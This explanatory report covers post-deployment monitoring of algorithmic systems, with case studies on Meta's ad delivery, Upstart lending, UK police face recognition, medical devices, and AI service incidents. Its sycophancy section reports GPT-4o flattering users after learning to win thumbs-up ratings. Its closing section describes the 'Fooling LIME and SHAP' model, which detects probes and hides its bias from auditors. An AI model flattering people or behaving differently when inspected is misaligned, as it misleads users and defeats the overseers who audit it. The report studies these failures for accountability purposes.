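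*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) adapts such bets to compare two groups directly. The agency takes one labelled case from each group at a time. If the system was wrong only about the minority applicant, the stake grows, for example by half. If it was wrong only about the other applicant, the stake shrinks by half. Otherwise the stake stays the same. If the error rate is 20% for minority applicants and 5% for the others, it takes about 60 pairs to multiply the stake by 20.

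The same test works for approval rates. It also allows oversampling if the agency knows each case's chance of selection, so the agency can reuse labels it collected for another purpose. However, the basic test checks for any difference, so with enough data it will raise an alarm even about a trivial one.

### Groups that nobody chose in advance

A monitor that checks sex and race separately can miss a disparity that affects a combination of the two. Suppose the error rate is 8% for White men and Black women but 2% for White women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size. The error rate is then 5% for men, women, Black people and White people. Kearns and colleagues called this problem *fairness gerrymandering* in 2018.

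If the agency checks every combination of characteristics, it soon has little data on each one. With two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, there are 40 combinations, and an audit of 400 applications includes only ten people from each on average. The agency would also need to correct for false alarms in the same way as when it runs 50 monitors at once.

A harmful disparity may also affect a group that has no legal name, such as people with two part-time jobs. The agency can look for such groups by training a second model, for example a small decision tree, to predict which audited decisions were wrong. Suppose the tree finds that six of the 12 applicants with two jobs received a wrong decision. That error rate is high, but the tree may have considered hundreds of possible groups, and some will have a high error rate by chance. The agency therefore needs to draw a fresh sample of,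 say, 100 applicants with two jobs and test only that group.

The search can find only groups that the agency's data can describe. Dolin and colleagues propose keeping clinical and demographic data that the model does not use, so that hospitals can also use it to look for affected patients. They still consider identifying the subgroups most affected by a decline in performance an open problem.

### Guessing who belongs to a group

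Many organisations don't know the race of the people they make decisions about, sometimes because the law limits what they can ask. They can invite people to state it, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. In the United States, lenders and platforms often use *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. If half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in a certain neighbourhood, someone there with that surname has a 75% chance of being Black.

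Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes a disparity look smaller. Suppose the true error rate is 20% for Black applicants and 5% for White applicants. If a fifth of the people whom the method classifies as Black are actually White, and a twentieth of those it classifies as White are actually Black, the measured rates are:

- for people classified as Black: 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 5% = 17%
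- for people classified as White: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

The measured gap is about 11 points instead of 15. This calculation assumes that a wrong guess about race is unrelated to how the system treats the person, which may be false. BISG identifies Black people most easily in neighbourhoods where few people of other races live. If a lender has equal numbers of Black applicants from those neighbourhoods and from elsewhere, and refuses 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, the true refusal rate for Black applicants is 20%. A monitor that identifies only the first group will measure 30%. Using inferred race can therefore make a disparity look larger or smaller, and a bigger sample doesn't correct this.

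The organisation also has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, someone with a 55% chance of being Black counts as Black and someone with a 45% chance does not. A higher cut-off leads to fewer wrong guesses but leaves more people out, and those who remain are less typical of the group.

### Housing adverts on Facebook

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which Facebook users saw housing adverts. The two sides settled within a week, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts and agreed to build a *Variance Reduction System*. Court oversight of the agreement was to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department.

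Meta's system compares the people who could have seen an advert with those who did. If men and women should each receive half of an advert's showings, but women receive 60%, the variance is 10%, because Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men. Meta measures the variance repeatedly while the advert runs, and raises or lowers its bids to show the advert to particular users. Meta can do this without labels because the system compares showings, not errors.

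The settlement set targets for the share of housing adverts that must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checked the results every four months. The March and October editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) give these figures for adverts with more than 1,000 showings:

| Measure | Target | September to December 2023 | May to August 2024 |
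|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% of adverts | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, though at first only narrowly for race. It estimates race using BISG with a 50% cut-off. Guidehouse found that other cut-offs changed the results on artificial data, but accepted 50% as standard practice.

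The outside review also revealed a fault. Meta uses a sample of users to estimate who could have seen an advert, and questions about this sampling led it to discover that many samples were too small. In late 2023, about one in ten contained less than 75% of the users Meta had requested. Guidehouse calculated that this could not have changed the verdict, and by mid-2024 the sampling met its standard. The fault shows that a monitoring system can fail unnoticed even when lawyers and a court are watching it.

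Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts and declared one in each pair as a housing advert, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the right balance from the corrected adverts, which favours the system somewhat, but the effect was large.

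Alongside this improvement, the system reduced the number of people adverts reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of the six tests of a hair product advert that would normally have gone mostly to Black women, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared. This is called *levelling down*, and the settlement's targets allow it.

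Imana and colleagues also found gaps in what the settlement measures. It counts showings rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance. It also gives every advert the same weight, however many times it is shown. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% had 79% of the showings. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the adverts that account for most showings. There is no evidence that it did so, but Guidehouse did not receive data that would rule out every such problem.

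Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it had no agreed targets. Black users made up 43% to 44% of the hair-product advert's audience when Imana and colleagues declared it as a housing advert, but 55% to 60% when they declared it as employment or credit, which was close to the 60% to 65% without the system. The difference suggests that the targets mattered more than the technology, though these tests used only one advert.

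Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system does not cover combinations of race and sex. An advert could therefore meet both targets and still reach too few Black women.

### The monitor of Upstart's lending model

Upstart's AI models help banks decide who gets a personal loan, partly based on applicants' education. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that similar applicants paid more if they had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this, but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. The firm's fourth and final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes the results.

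The monitor, Relman Colfax, compared approval rates using the *adverse impact ratio*. If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, the ratio is 0.80. Relman Colfax considered a disparity large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90, a stricter limit than the 0.80 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female borrowers did not exceed the monitor's limits. The monitor did not test some other groups, including Native Americans, because estimates for them were too unreliable.

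The finding of a ratio below 0.90 was a reason to look for another model that performed about as well as Upstart's with a smaller disparity. It did not prove illegal discrimination. The comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, as Relman Colfax explained in an earlier report. The monitor also found no evidence that any single input acted as a stand-in for race, national origin or sex. Monitoring outcomes therefore revealed a disparity that inspecting the inputs one at a time did not explain.

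Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. During the monitoring, it adopted the 0.90 limit and improved the tests it runs before each model update. It also restricted some inputs that might reveal whether an applicant was 62 or older.

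The monitor found an alternative model that would probably have reduced the disparity for Black applicants, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The two sides then could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should give up for such an alternative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model is 80.0% accurate, with a likely range of 79% to 81%, and the fairer model is 79.6% accurate. Relman Colfax would accept the fairer model, because 79.6% is within the current model's range. Upstart measures the difference between the models directly. Two models tested on the same loans make many of the same mistakes, so Upstart may find that the difference is 0.4 points, give or take 0.1, and reject the fairer model as clearly less accurate.

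Upstart argued that its lenders and investors are very sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that a difference in accuracy can be real but too small to matter, and that lenders will rarely if ever adopt an alternative if it has to be exactly as accurate as the current model. That seems right, since developers optimise the current model for the same measure they use to compare it with alternatives. But the width of the current model's range is an odd standard for deciding which differences matter, because it can depend on the amount of test data. A fixed margin, like the one Dolin and colleagues recommend for tests of declining performance, would make the choice explicit. The monitoring ended in March 2024 without an agreement, and Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

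### Police searches for faces

British police use face recognition to compare pictures of unknown suspects, for instance from CCTV, with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Ordinary monitoring would have trouble finding errors, because police often don't know who the person in the picture is.

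The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) therefore reports a separate test of the software with 401 volunteers, whose identities and self-described ethnicity were known. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, divided almost equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. Some searches included the volunteer's own photo in the database and others left it out. When it was left out, any match was a false positive.

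The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and police can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. The threshold had a large effect on the results:

| Threshold | Correct matches found, everyone | False positives, White men | False positives, Black men | False positives, White women | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
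| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for all women and 5.5% for all Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%, about 25 times the rate for Black men, a gap that neither of those figures reveals. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, but even the lower figure is far above the rate for Black men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

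A threshold of 0.90 removed all the false positives but created a different disparity. The software then found 98% of the correct matches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing between unequal rates of missed matches, which may let an offender go free, and unequal rates of false matches, which may make an innocent person a suspect.

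That innocent person is someone in the database, not the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if the people in the pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people police arrest. Black women make up about 1% of arrests in the data it used but would be 9% of the top false matches, while White men make up 69% of arrests and would be 29% of the top false matches. The shares of false matches also depend on the test database, which had far more photos of Black women than an ordinary police database probably does.

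The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This definition is generous because a difference is less likely to be significant in a smaller test. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, the laboratory could not treat the 1.2% rate for Black women as significantly different from the 0% rate for Black men, though the gap might well be real. The same caution applies to the live face recognition that London's police use. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that an earlier test found no significant differences by race, age or sex at thresholds of 0.6 or above.

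The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, responded that it had bought a new algorithm, which an independent test found could run at settings with no significant differences between groups. It planned to try the algorithm in real police work in early 2026. It also pointed out that a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every possible match, a step the laboratory's test did not cover.

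Raising the threshold was an easier remedy for the police, but it gave them fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was not told about the bias until late November or early December 2025, even though it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

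## What happens after an alarm, and how well monitoring has worked in practice

British police forces kept using face recognition software that they knew was biased, so finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. Sometimes nobody has decided how to respond to a fault. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

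Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency's CUSUM chart raises an alarm in June, after experts find 40 errors in 400 audited applications instead of the usual 20. The agency now has to confirm the alarm, limit the harm, find the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked.

### From the alarm to the repair

An alarm can also occur when the system hasn't changed. A new expert may be stricter than the others, or somebody may have drawn the whole sample from one office. A second expert can decide the 40 cases again, mixed with some that the first expert considered correct, without seeing the first expert's verdicts. The agency should also audit a fresh sample, because a sample that triggers an alarm is more likely than most to contain an unusually high number of errors by chance.

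If the fresh sample confirms an error rate of about 10%, the agency should limit the harm before it knows the cause. It has three main options:

- It can go back to the previous version of the system. This is quick, but it helps only if an update caused the problem.
- It can restrict the system, for example by letting it approve applications but sending the 2,100 monthly refusals to caseworkers. At half an hour each, that is 1,050 hours of work, or about seven full-time jobs.
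- It can return every decision to caseworkers, which would take 5,000 hours a month, or more than 30 full-time jobs. An agency that has let most of its caseworkers go since launch can't do this at short notice.

Somebody also needs the authority to choose. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) describes a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, who urged hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce an AI device. A hospital has to decide who may override a single output, who may suspend the device across a unit, and who may declare it safe to use again.

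The agency can then look for the cause. These are some of the places where the fault could be:

| Place | Example | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The payroll feed stops including bonuses | Recorded incomes differ from payslips |
| Model | The supplier's update handles self-employed people badly | The old version decides the same applications correctly |
| Software around the model | Somebody enters the wrong cut-off | The scores are right but the decisions are wrong |
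| Users | Caseworkers overrule correct decisions | The system's own error rate hasn't changed |
| Outside world | The legislature raises the income ceiling | Most errors concern people just above the old ceiling |

If the agency has kept the old version, it can rerun June's 400 audited applications through that version without collecting new labels. If the old version gets only 5% of them wrong, the update is probably the cause. If both versions get 10% wrong, the problem is more likely to be in the data or the law.

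Knowing the cause also helps the agency find the people it has harmed. If the fault lasted six weeks, the agency made about 1,500 wrong decisions, twice the usual number, but the alarm doesn't show which decisions were wrong. Once the agency knows that the feed dropped bonuses, it can look up everyone whose payslip included one and decide those cases again.

Checking the repair can take more labels than raising the alarm did. Before the agency restores the system, it should have good evidence that the error rate is below 7%, the reference rate plus the two-point margin. In a sample of 400 cases, the system would pass with 19 errors or fewer, and a system with a true error rate of 5% would pass slightly less than half the time. With 1,600 cases it would pass about 95% of the time, but the experts would need 800 hours to label them. Until the check is complete, the agency could run the repaired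 system silently while caseworkers make the decisions, and those decisions would also supply labels.

### Which input, and what happened to it

Engineers can use explanation methods to narrow down the search. A 2023 method called Explanatory Performance Estimation divides an estimated change in performance among the input features, much as SHAP divides a score. Suppose the agency starts with its old applications and replaces parts of them with data that look like June's:

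- With only the incomes replaced, the estimated error rate rises from 5% to 8.5%.
- With only the savings replaced, it rises to 5.5%.
- With both replaced, it is 10%.

Income adds 3.5 points if it comes first and 4.5 if it comes after savings, an average of four. Savings add one on average, so the engineers should look at income first. This kind of explanation concerns a fall in performance across many cases, and the engineers can test it by comparing recorded incomes with payslips. An approximate answer is less of a problem here than for an applicant who cannot check it.

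The attribution does not show whether applicants have become poorer or the payroll feed has lost their bonuses. The agency may have to retrain the model in the first case, but in the second it should repair the feed.

Leest and colleagues use the example of a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel to show how much this distinction matters. Users who start listening less are more likely to cancel. But recorded listening also falls if a *join* fails, meaning that the software cannot match users to their listening records and fills in zeros. Users with these false zeros are no more likely to cancel than before.

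Leest and colleagues simulated both changes, separately and together, and estimated the model's F1 score without using the new labels. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged users who cancel with the share of cancelling users whom the model flags. One method gave more weight to old cases that resembled the new ones. The other, *optimal transport*, matched new cases to old ones and assumed that the correct answers had stayed the same. Feature attribution of the kind described above relies on this second technique. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true F1 score on average:

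| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting old cases | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for one cause, but for the other it was less accurate than assuming that performance hadn't changed. That assumption was also more accurate than the methods when both changes happened together. This demonstration used one dataset, but it shows that a sophisticated estimate can mislead engineers who have guessed the wrong cause.

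The proposed remedy is to record what happens at each step of the data pipeline, so that engineers know which joins failed and which tables are out of date. They can then reproduce those faults on old cases with known answers. Suppose the benefits agency's feed has lost the bonuses and its savings data are a week old. With both faults reproduced, the error rate on the old cases is 10%. Restoring only the bonuses lowers it to 6%, while updating only the savings data lowers it to 9%, so the agency should repair the bonuses first. The size of a fault is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns may hardly matter, while a short delay in updating one important feature may do a lot of damage.

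The method requires records of the pipeline that many organisations may not have, and it can only reproduce faults that those records reveal.

### When retraining builds the fault in

Retraining is a good repair if the world has changed and the new labels are right. If the legislature raises the income ceiling, a model can learn the new ceiling by retraining on applications that experts decided under the new law. Retraining on the past two years of decisions would mostly teach it the old ceiling.

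If the data are faulty, retraining can make the model depend on the fault. Suppose the streaming service has 1,000 users. Of the 100 who don't listen, 60 will cancel, and of the 900 active users, 90 will. When the join fails for half of the users, 450 active users seem inactive. Of the 550 users who then have no recorded activity, 105, or 19%, cancel.

A model retrained on this data learns that a user with no recorded activity has a 19% risk of cancelling, which is correct as long as the join is broken. When somebody repairs the join, the only users with no recorded activity are the 100 who really don't listen, and 60% of them will cancel. The model still predicts 19% for them, so its predictions get worse after the repair, and the engineers may well blame the repair.

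Labels that depend on the model's own decisions cause a similar problem. In the earlier sepsis example, treatment halved the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis. If the hospital retrained its model on the recorded outcomes, the model would predict half the real risk for such patients. Doctors might then treat fewer of them, and more would develop sepsis.

In their 2026 review of monitoring in production, Naveed and colleagues found only two kinds of technique that respond to a problem by changing the system: automated retraining, with or without human involvement, and *guardrails*, which block or alter unacceptable outputs. Retraining automatically after every drift alarm is risky because it skips the step of finding out what went wrong.

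### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic* (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that other changes,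 such as those to the model's memory of past conversations, might have contributed.

The update did well in evaluations on fixed sets of questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

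The user trial was probably a poor check for this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on those. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had the same problem.

Once the update was public, OpenAI reacted quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | The release begins |
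| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model isn't behaving as intended, and changes its standing instructions that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

User feedback helped reveal the problem within days, and it was easy to contain because a working older version was available. Monitoring after launch therefore worked better than testing before it, although many people used the faulty model in the meantime. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

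### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

The OpenAI case involved a change to the model itself. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers because of faults in the software and servers that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what happened:

| Fault | Start | Requests affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix from September 4 |
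| A wrong setting put out-of-place characters into answers, such as Thai script in English text | August 25 | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on September 2 |
| An error in choosing the next word | August 25 or 26 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks from September 4 |

The first fault was small until August 29, when a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong type of server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected this way. Their follow-up questions were likely to go to the same place, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

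The cause of the third fault was hard to find. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and picks one at random from the likely ones. Different parts of this calculation used different levels of numerical precision, so they could produce different results for which token was the most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the selection. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had corrected the underlying cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only under certain conditions. Whether the fault appeared could depend on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

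Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. It gives several reasons why it took so long:

- Its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.
- The evaluation results were noisy, and the company relied on them too heavily.
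- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.
- The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause.

The first fault would have been hard to detect even with good labels, because it affected only a small share of requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of answers are normally bad, and that sending requests to the wrong server adds 50 percentage points to that rate. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.4%, and a conventional test would need about 24,000 labelled answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 16% go there, the rate rises to 13%, and about 80 answers would be enough. Anthropic could have found the fault much sooner if it had thought to compare results between groups of servers.

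The company promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because their reports had helped isolate the faults.

### Claude Code in 2026

About half a year later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

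- On March 4, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence. Users thought the loss was too large, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change that should have deleted old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic corrected this on April 10.
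- On April 16, it told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The second change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so newer models may become useful for locating faults. However, being given the faulty code made the bug easier to find.

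In 2026, Anthropic's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described, despite the improvements it had announced in 2025. That is discouraging, but the two incidents differed somewhat. The 2026 faults were in the program around the model, so continuous tests of the model alone would not have found them. The first change worked as intended, and Anthropic had measured the loss of quality but misjudged how much users would mind.

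The delay damaged trust. Fortune (2026) reports that several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt the company had denied a problem they could plainly see. An organisation that trusts its own measurements over complaints risks this reaction whenever the measurements miss a problem.

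All of these accounts come from the companies and concern faults that users noticed. A company has little reason to publish a fault that its monitors caught before anyone complained, so these incidents cannot show how often monitoring succeeds.

### Evidence from surveys of practice

There is little better evidence elsewhere. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 78 sources on monitoring approaches and tools, of which only nine include an evaluation in live production. Another 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings. The other 45 report no formal evaluation, and most of them are websites of monitoring tools. One vendor says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, which shows that it sells but not that it finds faults. Another claims that its customers resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster, but reports no formal evaluation.

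Even the sources that include evaluations mostly measure technical performance, such as how accurately or quickly a tool detects a problem. They rarely examine whether monitoring improved results for the organisation or the people it serves.

The review also suggests that organisations are much better equipped to raise alarms than to deal with them. Software usually detects the problem and sends the alert, but people still do most of the diagnosis. The most frequently reported difficulty, mentioned by 31 sources, is finding the cause among many connected components. Thirty report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, but only ten offer anything to address this. Another 15 report problems with the alerts themselves, such as badly chosen thresholds that produce so many alarms that engineers start to ignore them.

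None of the 94 sources in the review covers monitoring for every layer of a system, and only two cover monitoring for concept drift. Most concentrate on the model's inputs and outputs. The servers that run the model, where Anthropic's 2025 faults occurred, receive the least attention.

Rao and colleagues list the barriers that practitioners and researchers describe. These are some that apply to all kinds of monitoring:

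| Area | Barriers |
|---|---|
| Methods | No trusted standards; measures that suit one use may not suit another; logs can expose private data |
| Visibility | Customers know little about a supplier's model, and suppliers know little about how customers use it |
| Pace of change | Suppliers add features faster than customers can arrange to monitor them |
| Incentives | Competition rewards speed; companies gain little from reporting incidents |
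| Resources | Monitoring costs money and computing power, and qualified staff are hard to find |

Participants also mentioned paperwork, which can delay a study of real use by months, and employees who use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer cannot monitor. The list shows what practitioners find difficult, but not how much each barrier matters. Better statistics would help with only some of these barriers. The benefits agency could have an excellent test for changes in the error rate and still learn nothing if its supplier didn't announce updates and nobody was assigned to read the alerts.

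### AI medical devices in the United States

Few AI health tools appear to have a plan for monitoring after launch, even though medicine should be one of the better cases, with a regulator and a long tradition of looking for harm after a product is on sale. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. The figure goes back to a 2024 study by Muralidharan and colleagues of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, which found that the public documents for 9.0% of them included a prospective study for surveillance after launch. Some manufacturers may have had plans that the documents didn't mention.

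Evidence from before launch is also thin. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) covers the 1,357 devices cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had evaluations of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. So far, then, the argument that doctors may rely on an opaque system because tests have shown it helps patients applies to very few of these devices.

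AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 of which were associated with 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so many of these devices may have been faulty from the start rather than deteriorating later. The number of recalls doesn't show how many faults went unnoticed.

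Manufacturers could also prepare better for repairs. The FDA lets them submit a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), which describes future updates and how the manufacturer will test them, so that they can make those updates without a new application. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most makers of AI devices don't use such plans. A manufacturer without one may have to wait for a new review before correcting a model that has deteriorated.

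The FDA has been looking for better monitoring methods. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on detecting changes in a device's inputs, monitoring its outputs and understanding why its performance varies. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the agency said the request did not create new expectations for companies.

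On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate devices over time, according to Health Data Management. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that ECRI will set up an advisory group of hospitals, analyse more than 12 months of data, and publish evaluation reports and interactive dashboards.

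Unlike a single hospital, a monitoring system that covers many hospitals could collect enough cases to detect rare errors. It could also show whether a device has deteriorated everywhere or only at one site, which would help to locate the cause. But it would still need correct answers to compare with the device's outputs, and doctors' reactions to the device would still affect the recorded outcomes.

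ECRI has also extended its problem reporting network to collect reports of individual errors and near misses involving AI. Like complaints, these reports may reveal a new kind of failure long before the dashboards do. Yesil reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months of data collection begin after that, the first full results will not be available before spring 2028.

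## Whether explanations of single decisions expose errors and bias

Monitoring's patchy record so far is a reason to prefer explanations only if they work better. To expose a fault, an explanation must describe the model correctly, and its reader must recognise the fault and act on it. Experiments have found failures at both steps.

### How LIME and SHAP compute an attribution

LIME and SHAP, the two best-known attribution methods, never look inside a model. They send it altered cases and watch how the output changes. Take the refused applicant at the invented benefits agency, who had an income of £1,450, savings of £6,000 and a score of 0.35. LIME would explain the refusal like this:

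1. It makes many copies of the application and adds a random amount to each entry, so one copy might have an income of £1,390 and savings of £6,700.
2. It runs the copies through the system and records their scores.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the real application.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted scores. The formula might show that each extra £100 of income lowers the score by 0.10, and each extra £1,000 of savings lowers it by 0.01.

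In symbols, LIME looks for the simple function g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (f(x′) − g(x′))² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x′ is an altered copy, π measures how close the copy is to the real case, and Ω is a penalty for complicated formulas. SHAP instead replaces some of the applicant's details with those of other applicants, as in the earlier example, and divides the change in the score among the details.

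Both methods therefore depend on how the model treats applications that nobody submitted. Some of these are unrealistic, such as one from a 19-year-old with 30 years of pension contributions.

### A racist model with innocent explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this weakness to hide a model's bias. Their model has three parts:

- a biased rule, which labels every Black defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk
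- an innocent rule, which uses only a made-up feature unrelated to race
- a detector, which guesses whether a case is real or an altered copy.

The model applies the biased rule to cases that seem real and the harmless rule to all others. It therefore discriminates against real people but appears unbiased when tested with LIME or SHAP.

They tried this on records of 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS had scored, on crime data from 1,994 US communities, and on 1,000 German loan applicants, where the biased rule used sex instead of race. The table shows how often the trick removed race or sex from first place in the explanation, and how often the disguised model still gave the same answer as the biased rule:

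| Data | LIME: bias hidden | LIME: same answer | SHAP: bias hidden | SHAP: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and the made-up feature a weight of zero before the attack. Afterward, it gave race a weight of zero and the made-up feature a weight of 0.42.

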